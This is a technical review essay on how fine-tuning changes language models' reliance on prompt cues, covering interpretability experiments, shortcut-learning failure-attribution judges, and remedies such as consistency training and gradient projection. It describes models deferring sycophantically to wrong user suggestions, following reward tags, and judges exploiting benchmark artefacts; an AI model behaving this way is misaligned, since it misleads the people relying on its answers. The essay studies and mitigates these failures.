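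Even when each model gets the format it was trained for, flip rate and average susceptibility rank the base and tuned models differently. On a fixed set of 383 items, the Llama base model in plain text flipped on 77% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the Tulu version in chat format flipped on 63%. But average susceptibility was 0.31 for the base model and 0.47 for the tuned one. This may be because a less confident model can flip after a smaller change in probability.

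Format can also distort measurements inside the network. Zhou (2026) found this in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, which studies how models look up a fact in a list. Given "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", a model could find Bob's food by his name or by the fact's place in the list. Zhou recorded how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to the same vector for a question about the first fact of a new list often made the model answer from the second fact.

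The same method works for longer lists. With four facts, the edit produced the intended answer this often:

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.0% | 72.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9% | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, tuning accounts for a difference of 8 points and the chat format for 24. Someone who compared the base model in plain text with the tuned model in chat format would attribute all 32 points to tuning. Tuning made the larger difference in Llama and Gemma, so format doesn't generally matter more. The Gemma base figure is less comparable because that model wrote full sentences, which Zhou had to score differently.

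All five base models therefore locate facts by order of mention to some degree. Zhou found this in OLMo-2-7B after 42 billion tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the first pretraining stage. Fine-tuning that increases a model's reliance on position could adjust this existing mechanism.

### Cue-following from training without cues

If a model could learn to follow cues only from examples that contain them, fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data wouldn't teach it to do so. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 generic Tulu-3 examples, none of which contained a cue.

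On 400 items chosen because Meta's own tuned Llama flipped on them, the cue-follow rate in chat format rose from about 20% to between 86% and 94%, depending on the sample of examples. The Tulu model trained on the full 939,000 examples had a rate of 80%. Training on 200 coding examples also raised the rate, to between 81% and 91%.

The newly tuned models relied largely on the same heads. Replacing the outputs of the eight heads found in Meta's model reversed 54% to 73% of the flips after generic training and 37% to 58% after training on code. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads reversed at most 4%.

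The brief training also taught the base model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, which it could barely do before. The trained model answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly without the cue, compared with 73% for the full Tulu model. Cue-following may therefore have appeared only because the model had begun to answer. Gupta and colleagues likewise conclude that it was a side effect of learning the format.

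Placing eight generic exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question raised the base model's cue-follow rate from 22% to 69% without changing any weights. This is the clearest evidence for an existing mechanism, since whatever the model used must already have been in its weights.

The conversational roles seem to matter. With the roles marked, the model flipped on 46% of the 41 items it answered correctly with either version. It flipped on none of them when the researchers wrote the same eight exchanges without marking who was speaking. In Gemma-2-2b, the rates on 42 items were 17% with the roles marked and 0% without. Each comparison rests on only 11 different questions, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

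Adding a single vector to the base model's activations at the last token had a similar effect. The vector was the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations at layer 12 on prompts without cues. Adding it raised the base model's cue-follow rate from 18% to 87% on 120 items, above the tuned model's 78%, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. With the vector added, the base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without the cue, compared with 79% for the tuned model, so the vector reproduced the cue-following better than the accuracy.

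### The final reinforcement learning stage

Checkpoints from each stage of training are public for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, so Gupta and colleagues could compare the models after DPO with the final ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, by between 0.009 and 0.116, and 11 of these rises remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

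The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, which didn't change. Its reinforcement learning stage altered the weights 45 times less than the same stage in the 8-billion-parameter model, so this result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

The size of the rise also depended on the cue. On the original four kinds of cue, the 8-billion Tulu model's susceptibility to wrongly labelled examples rose by 0.132, but its susceptibility to suggested answers rose by only 0.009, which could be chance. (It rose more on another set of suggested answers with milder wording.)

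These comparisons use released checkpoints and have no control checkpoint given the same amount of additional training of another kind, so we can't tell whether the rewards caused the rise or whether more DPO would have had the same effect. The rest of the training recipe matters too. Meta's tuned Llama, which starts from the same base model as Tulu-3, had a susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower than the final Tulu-3 model.

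### Swapping attention between two stages

To find out where the rise came from, Gupta and colleagues ran one checkpoint with the attention weights that the other had computed for the same prompt. They did this in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer with a reader head (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B). Everything else came from the receiving checkpoint. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

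M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

For example, if susceptibility is 0.30 after DPO and 0.36 after reinforcement learning, and the swap raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.342, then M = (0.342 − 0.30) / (0.36 − 0.30) = 0.7.

On questions with suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu, depending on which checkpoint received the swap, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. Answers to questions without the cue stayed correct. Most of the difference between the stages can therefore pass through attention in these layers. However, M is a fraction of a small difference, and the tests had only 57 and 54 items.

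Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so the researchers also swapped attention in other sets of layers as controls. They had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference.

Layer 17 contains Tulu's main writer head, so it may be another part of the same route. Swapping that layer alone produced a shift of 0.64 to 0.68, and swapping it together with the middle layers produced a shift of 0.88 to 0.89. A second round of controls excluded the middle layers and every layer with a reader or writer head. In each model, none of the 20 new random sets produced a shift as large as 0.3 in either direction. This supports the explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the first result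 and tested it on the same items.

The swap also worked on two kinds of cue that weren't used to find the heads. Three of the four cases had a measurable difference, and the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of it. Tulu again failed to meet the preset limit for controls, because one random set reached 0.47.

Gupta and colleagues list 13 preset rules that their results didn't meet. Some concern minor tests, but others limit the account of how the heads work. For example, changing the attention of the three reader heads alone had no useful effect in Tulu and moved about 0.36 of the difference in OLMo, less than the rule required, so reader heads can't be the whole explanation. They recorded the rules in their own log, without an outside timestamp, but reporting so many failures makes selective reporting less likely.

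Swapping only the query vectors moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo and 46% to 50% in Tulu, more than swapping the keys or values. This suggests that the final stage mainly changed the queries that the middle layers use to select context. The same layers already affected susceptibility in the base models. In the Llama base model, raising their attention to the cue from zero to four times its natural level increased susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, though the swapped attention could reflect new computation in earlier layers.

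### The same heads after training on conflicting texts

Gupta and Gupta tested whether the adjustment hypothesis also holds when a supplied text contradicts a model's memory. The two studies share a first author, so they aren't fully independent. The researchers trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each version, they took the answers that matched either the text or the memorised fact and measured the share that matched the text.

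The starting model followed the text 55.8% of the time. Supervised training that included conflicting texts raised this to 62.0%, and DPO raised it to 64.6%. DPO had a much larger effect on questions like those used in the DPO training, where it raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

They then disabled heads one at a time to find the eight most important in each of six versions. In every version, seven or eight of these were the same as in the starting model, while two random sets of eight from the model's 336 heads would share 0.2 heads on average. None of the shared heads was among the eight most important for recalling a fact from memory.

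Gupta and Gupta also calculated the difference between the starting model's average vectors when it followed the text and when it followed its memory. Adding this difference to the starting model, without any training, produced only 35% of the gain from DPO.

Subtracting the same vector from the model trained on conflicting texts reduced its rate of following the text to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% when a random vector was subtracted. Before this training, the model had followed the text 46.7% of the time on a related measure. The subtraction seems to have removed more than training had added, which suggests that it impairs the use of texts in general. The result is weaker evidence that training worked through this vector in particular.

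The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the shared heads may have formed then rather than during pretraining. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge this and add that a stable set of heads can't rule out new computation in places they didn't measure.

Their results on reinforcement learning differ from those for Tulu and OLMo. Five versions trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, followed the text about as often as before. Four of the five had no reward aimed at this behavior. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't strengthen every kind of reliance on the prompt, and its effect probably depends on the rewards and the data.

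### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the idea that the mechanism stays stable during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B base models on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment, and repeatedly mapped the circuit for each task. The connections between components changed substantially, much more in attention than in the feed-forward step of each layer. On one task, called Gender, many of the critical components changed even though the models were already more than 85% accurate before fine-tuning.

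To measure the change, they estimate the causal effect I of every connection e on the output, before and after training, and add up the differences:

distance = Σ_e | I_after(e) − I_before(e) |

This distance doesn't distinguish new connections from stronger ones. If two connections have effects of 0.1 each and training doubles both, the distance is 0.2. If training instead removes one and builds a new connection with an effect of 0.1, the distance is also 0.2. A large distance could therefore come from adjusting old connections, although the replaced components in the Gender task are harder to explain that way.

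Some of the apparent change in attention circuits may also be measurement noise. *Navigating by Old Maps* reports that attention circuits mapped from different samples of the same data agreed less well than circuits in the rest of the network. Two maps of the attention circuits would therefore differ somewhat even if training had changed nothing.

The studies also look at different levels of detail. A list of the eight most important heads can stay the same while the connections between them change. The models in *Navigating by Old Maps* were also trained for ten passes over task data, far more training than the 50 steps on generic examples that Gupta and colleagues used. Longer training on a narrow task may rebuild more of the network. Mapping the connections in Gupta and colleagues' models, or comparing the top heads before and after the ten passes, would show how far the findings conflict.

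None of these experiments involves a cue whose meaning the model had to learn from its fine-tuning data. A base model has seen many texts in which someone states an answer and others accept it, but pretraining is unlikely to have taught Qwen3 that "(Florp: 5)" marks the correct option. When Jia and Wu's models learned to follow that tag, at least the link between the tag and the answer must have been new, even if fine-tuning connected the tag to existing attention heads that select an option.

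Because the fine-tuning used LoRA, an experimenter could easily remove the adapter from one layer at a time to find where the tag loses its effect. If the tag lost its effect only when adapters were removed from the early layers, fine-tuning would probably have taught the model to recognise the tag and left the selection of the answer largely to heads it already had.

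## What follows when a decision must rest on the right evidence

A university that fine-tunes a model to sort applications needs to know what the model's decisions rest on, whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or strengthened an old one. The experiments so far suggest the following argument:

1. Fine-tuning can lower the loss through any cue that predicts the target, whether or not the cue is evidence for it.
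2. A model's reliance can therefore shift from one cue to another while its accuracy stays the same or rises.
3. In use, a cue that matched the correct answer in training can stop matching it.
4. So high accuracy on data like the training data doesn't show that a decision rests on the right evidence.

The conclusion is only about what accuracy can prove, so a model with high accuracy may still be using the right evidence. The biography experiment supports only the second premise, because nearly every cue in it pointed to the truth.

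A short calculation shows how little accuracy can reveal. Suppose a cue agrees with the correct answer in a share p of the test items. If a model is right on a share a of those items and a share b of the others, then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

With p = 0.98, a model that mostly follows the cue (a = 0.95, b = 0.10) scores 93.3%. A model that ignores the cue and is right on 93% of both groups scores 93.0%, so it ranks slightly lower on the test. If p falls to 0.70 in use, the first model's accuracy drops to 69.5%, while the second's stays at 93%.

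### When the cue is good evidence

People can disagree about whether a cue is spurious, since a user who writes "I think the answer is B" may know the subject. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore treat deference to users (sycophancy) as a failure within the generally useful ability to revise an answer in response to new information.

In one experiment, four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered multiple-choice questions that came with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The claim was attributed to different sources. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

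Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a model should shift toward a source's answer, and *BASIL* (2025) uses a Bayesian framework to separate sycophancy from rational updating. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. A source that is right 70% of the time says B. The odds become 4 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.7, which leaves A at 63%, so the model should keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, A drops to 17% and the model should switch.

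Some models fall well short of this standard. In a study of attention heads, Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b a cue that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model chose that option on 71% of 80 items, compared with 14% without the cue.

By Bayes' rule, the reward tags in Jia and Wu's training data were excellent evidence, since they marked the correct option every time. Nothing in that data showed that the tags would later be wrong. The objection therefore shows that following a cue can be reasonable in training and a mistake in use, but it doesn't defeat the argument.

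A model may also have to ignore a cue that predicts the correct decision well. If a university's rules say that only grades and a project plan count, an applicant's postcode is the wrong evidence even if it predicts the correct decision every year. Accuracy tests on real applications would not reveal that a model relied on the postcode, because the postcode would always lead it to the correct decision.

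### When fine-tuning isn't to blame

Base models also follow misleading cues, and fine-tuning sometimes reduces this, as Gupta and colleagues found with plain-text prompts. Older evidence of this in base models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

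The same kind of training can also raise susceptibility to some cues and lower it for others. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured susceptibility before and after training for more efficient reasoning. For cues in which a user suggests an answer, susceptibility changed by less than 0.03 in 22 of 26 settings and fell in the other four. But one training method raised the effect of a clinical "frequency" cue on Olmo3-7B by 0.146.

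These results don't refute the argument, which requires only that reliance can shift. They matter more for choosing a remedy. If a base model already follows a cue as often as the tuned model does, cleaning the fine-tuning data may not help much, which is a good reason to test both models.

### Judges that learned where the reasoning stops

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a clear case of the problem in a practical task. When an AI agent fails, developers can ask another model, called a judge, to read the log and identify the step that caused the failure. A good judge has to compare steps to detect, for example, that the agent declared a book ready to be placed although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there.

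Who&When Pro, a benchmark for locating errors in agent logs, creates failures by adding an instruction that makes an agent err at one step, and then lets the run continue. In the logs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. The last step with reasoning was therefore the faulty one in 310 of 311 logs, and a program could find it by checking only whether each step contains reasoning.

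Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these logs, with two training runs each, and tested them on logs from other tasks. They then added plausible text where the reasoning after the error was missing and left the error unchanged.

| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not fine-tuned | 57.2% | 9.0 |
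| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |

The same change lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. That drop might be small because the untuned model was rarely right to begin with, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 could have fallen by more than 50 points and fell by at most 9. A simple classifier that reads one step at a time, and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also fell by 9 points. The added text by itself therefore explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

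Adding a generic sentence to every step before the error did not worsen the performance of two of the fine-tuned judges, and neither did rewording the faulty step. This makes it more likely that the judges relied on where the reasoning stopped than on the wording of the log.

A cue-follow rate alone would not have shown this dependence. After the change, the last step with reasoning was step 30, but the fine-tuned judges moved at most 26 of 310 answers to that step. Every answer that became wrong named a step after the error, usually near the end of the log. A test should therefore record both how many answers move with a cue and how much accuracy falls when the cue moves.

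### Whether cues come apart in practice

Jia and Wu moved tags as a diagnostic test and don't claim that tags move this way in deployment. If a tag contradicts the correct answer once in 1,000 cases and the model then follows it 95% of the time, these mistakes add about one error per 1,000 decisions, which many organisations would accept.

The rate can rise sharply once people have a reason to change the cue, for example when applicants learn which phrase gets them an interview. In the ALFAgent logs, the cue would probably fail even if nobody changed it. An agent that makes its own mistake would usually keep writing down its reasoning, so real logs would look more like the changed ones.

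Xu and Gao also have some evidence from natural errors, which a second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes with artificially injected ones. A classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal vectors found 77.8% of the injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, with no training on the task, found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

The classifier seems to have learned a cue that is missing from natural failures, but the injected and natural failures also come from different tasks. All the coding failures were injected, and most failures in agentic tasks were natural. Within agentic tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, which could be chance. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the cue.

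### An audit for one decision

Jia and Wu propose an audit of the fields a model can see, and Xu and Gao propose a set of tests for benchmarks. The two fit together well, and with the precautions described earlier they give this procedure:

1. List everything the model can see, including scores, labels, file names, length and the order of documents. Search the rest of the input for copies of each field.
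2. Measure how well each item predicts the target alone, by training a simple classifier on that item and testing it on held-out cases. For a field that appears in few examples, calculate its reliability within those examples too. A tag on 1% of the training questions barely helps a classifier overall, but Jia and Wu's models still learned to follow one.
3. Starting with the best predictors, change one item at a time in held-out cases. Remove it, make it agree with the correct decision, and make it contradict the correct decision. Someone who knows the task should confirm that the correct decision hasn't changed.
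4. Make a change of similar size to something irrelevant, as a control.
5. Run every version through the base model and the tuned model in a format both can handle. A third model, fine-tuned on the same data without the field, helps to separate the effect of the field from the effect of training in general.
6. Report accuracy without the cue, accuracy with the misleading cue and the flip rate, and count unreadable answers. Report accuracy separately for unedited cases in which the cue alone gives the wrong answer.

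Asking the model for its reasons is easier but can't replace the audit. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues, such as a text's origin or date, to prompts that asked models to compare two answers. The models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue.

### A worked example with scholarship applications

Suppose a foundation fine-tunes a model to choose which scholarship applicants to interview. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The foundation's rules mention only grades and the project plan, and two assessors have checked that every decision in the training data follows them. The application portal also adds the line "Channel: partner" or "Channel: direct" to each file. Partner schools put forward only their best pupils, so this line alone predicts the correct decision in 91% of cases.

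In the second step of the audit, the channel line predicts the decision correctly 91% of the time, length does so 63% of the time, and the order of the attachments 51% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The foundation therefore tests the channel line first, on 400 new applications.

| Channel line | Base model correct | Tuned model correct |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 300 (75%) | 372 (93%) |
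| Removed | 296 (74%) | 336 (84%) |
| Contradicts the correct decision | 272 (68%) | 168 (42%) |

Fine-tuning was a success if we look only at the first row. The second row shows that about 10 of the 18 points gained don't depend on the channel line, so the tuned model learned something about grades and plans. But the third row shows that the channel line often outweighs the grades and plans.

To compare reliance fairly, the foundation looks at the 280 applications that both models judged correctly without the line. When the line contradicts the correct decision, the base model changes 25 of its decisions (9%) and the tuned model changes 140 (50%). As a control, the foundation alters the application number instead, and each model changes about 2% of its decisions. The reliance shift is therefore about 41 percentage points.

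The unedited files provide a check that doesn't depend on any artificial change. In 36 of the 400 applications, the line as submitted already contradicts the correct decision, and the tuned model is right on 15 of these (42%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 58%, and these applicants may be unusual in other ways.

Whether removing the line would improve accuracy depends on how often the line agrees with the correct decision. The tuned model is right on about 98% of the applications where it does and 42% of the others. If those rates hold and the line agrees with the correct decision in a proportion p of applications, the model's accuracy is 0.98p + 0.42(1 − p). This equals 84%, the model's accuracy without the line, when p is 0.75, so removing the line would improve accuracy if p fell below that. At the current reliability of 91%, the line adds nine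 points. If partner schools began to put forward every pupil and the reliability fell to 60%, accuracy with the line would drop to about 76%, and the foundation would do better without it.

This calculation matters only if the foundation may use the line. Under its rules, the foundation must base its decision on grades and the project plan, so the nine points don't justify keeping the line.

### Removing or decorrelating a field

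The foundation's simplest remedy is to delete the channel line from both the training data and the applications the model will sort. It should also look for other text that reveals the channel, such as the name of a partner school in a reference letter. The model will lose the accuracy that the line provided, though it may recover some of it in retraining by learning more from the grades and plans.

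If a field has to stay, the foundation can weaken its link with the target, for instance by shuffling the field's values in the training data. Lower cue reliability greatly reduced cue-following in Jia and Wu's experiments, but they describe removal and decorrelation as candidates that developers would need to test in their own pipelines. If someone can calculate the pattern in advance, another option is to supply it during training, as Ko and colleagues did with answer positions.

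These remedies work less well when the cue is spread over ordinary words. In the ALFAgent logs, a classifier could identify the faulty step every time from that step's own text. After Xu and Gao deleted phrases that recur in faulty steps, such as "repetitive loop", the classifier still found 98.4% of the faulty steps. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already" and "so". When another model paraphrased the faulty step's reasoning, the classifier still found the step in 273 of 285 logs. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* similarly calls paraphrasing a partial defence against spurious tokens in fine-tuning data.

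### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. In the simplest version, the model first answers a question q without the cue. Training then raises the probability of that answer, y₀, when the cue is present:

L = −log p(y₀ | q, cue)

A model that ignores the cue has the lowest loss it can reach, whether the cue is right or wrong.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared this version with three others on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One matches the model's internal activations between the two prompts, and another matches its attention. The third uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it. All four used 1,213 training questions that came with a suggested answer, and the suggestion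 was wrong in 80% of them.

Every method made the models follow wrong suggestions less, and accuracy on questions without a cue fell by at most five percentage points. But the models also followed right suggestions less, by about as much. On questions the models got wrong without help, the drop in following right suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop in following wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

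The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, the two methods that match internal activations or attention reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. The simplest version even made Llama follow them more than before. Reinforcement learning on Llama held up best. Its apparent success on Gemma came mostly from the model choosing option D more often after training.

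When correct cues lose influence, the harm depends on the cue. The foundation wants its model to ignore the channel line even when the line is correct, so losing that line's influence would do no harm. The loss matters more for suggestions from users, who may be right more often than chance, and most for actual evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, then either insisted on a wrong answer without support or gave the model a note supporting the correct one. They then used DPO to train models to withstand the unsupported pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up under this pressure fell by 32.9 points after training. The share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing the evidence also fell, by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the note was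 presented as a reference or as the user's own claim.

The trade-off doesn't always occur. On a set of questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training improved both behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on pressure and evidence together improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, which makes it look better than training on pressure alone. However, it failed in three of the four datasets for Qwen3-8B, which had yielded to pressure relatively rarely before training.

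A similar pattern appears in current commercial models. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 was also less likely to adopt the answer of a source described as trustworthy, doing so 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the correct one, so some of this resistance was a mistake.

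Opus 5 may hold its first answers more firmly. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model before and after measures against sycophancy, such as a system prompt that warned only about the user. These measures reduced the influence of trustworthy sources as well as that of the user. Across the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

A test that uses only wrong suggestions would count all of this resistance as an improvement. *SycoBench-600* (2026) therefore tests both right and wrong suggestions. It reports that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't show that it can tell which suggestions are right.

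### Gradient projection

Consistency training requires someone to know the cue in advance. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method, GRASP, that tries to find the unwanted pattern in the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. In each weight matrix that LoRA changed, find the single pattern that accounts for most of the change. Two vectors of length one describe it, v for the input the pattern responds to and u for the output it produces.
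3. Discard the trained adapter and start again. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that matches the pattern: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

If u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the third step changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other numbers unchanged. Training can still change the weights in every other direction.

The method assumes that the spurious factor pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the real task pushes them in many different ways. Let s be the average strength of the spurious push relative to that of the task, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough data, the overlap between the pattern GRASP finds and the true spurious pattern is at least about

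1 − 2 / (s√r)

This guarantees an overlap of 0.9 (1 is a perfect match) when s = 5 and r = 16, but gives no guarantee when s = 1 and r = 4. GRASP removes the largest pattern in both cases, so someone still has to judge whether that pattern is spurious.

In their main test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The model gave such answers 4.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0% of the time with GRASP. It still learned the training task, with vulnerabilities in 92.3% of its code, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, they trained a model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, and GRASP cut its rightward drift on other political topics by more than half.

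GRASP requires a second training run. It is less clear whether it would work on context cues, because these tests concern a model's general persona or political slant, not a cue in the prompt. A reward tag might produce the consistent push GRASP needs, but learning to answer with a single letter could produce an equally consistent push, and removing that would hurt performance on the task. A good test would be to apply GRASP to Jia and Wu's training data and then move the tag.

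GRASP also doesn't change what the base model had already learned. This protects useful knowledge, but it means the method isn't designed to remove cue-following learned in pretraining.

### Scaling down attention to the cue

Another remedy, which needs no training, is to reduce the model's attention to the cue as it answers. In their study of attention heads, Gupta and colleagues multiplied this attention by a factor λ in every layer. As they lowered λ, the cue's effect gradually shrank, and at λ = 0 Gemma-2-2b chose the wrong option no more often than without a cue.

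At λ = 0.1, the intervention removed 75% of the added flips in Gemma-2-2b when the suggestion was wrong, but it also removed 76% of the accuracy gain from correct suggestions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%, which may be a better tradeoff, but that test had only 40 items per condition.

The method requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of where the cue is. Someone who knows where the cue is can often delete it from the prompt instead, so scaling is mainly useful when the cue should keep some influence.
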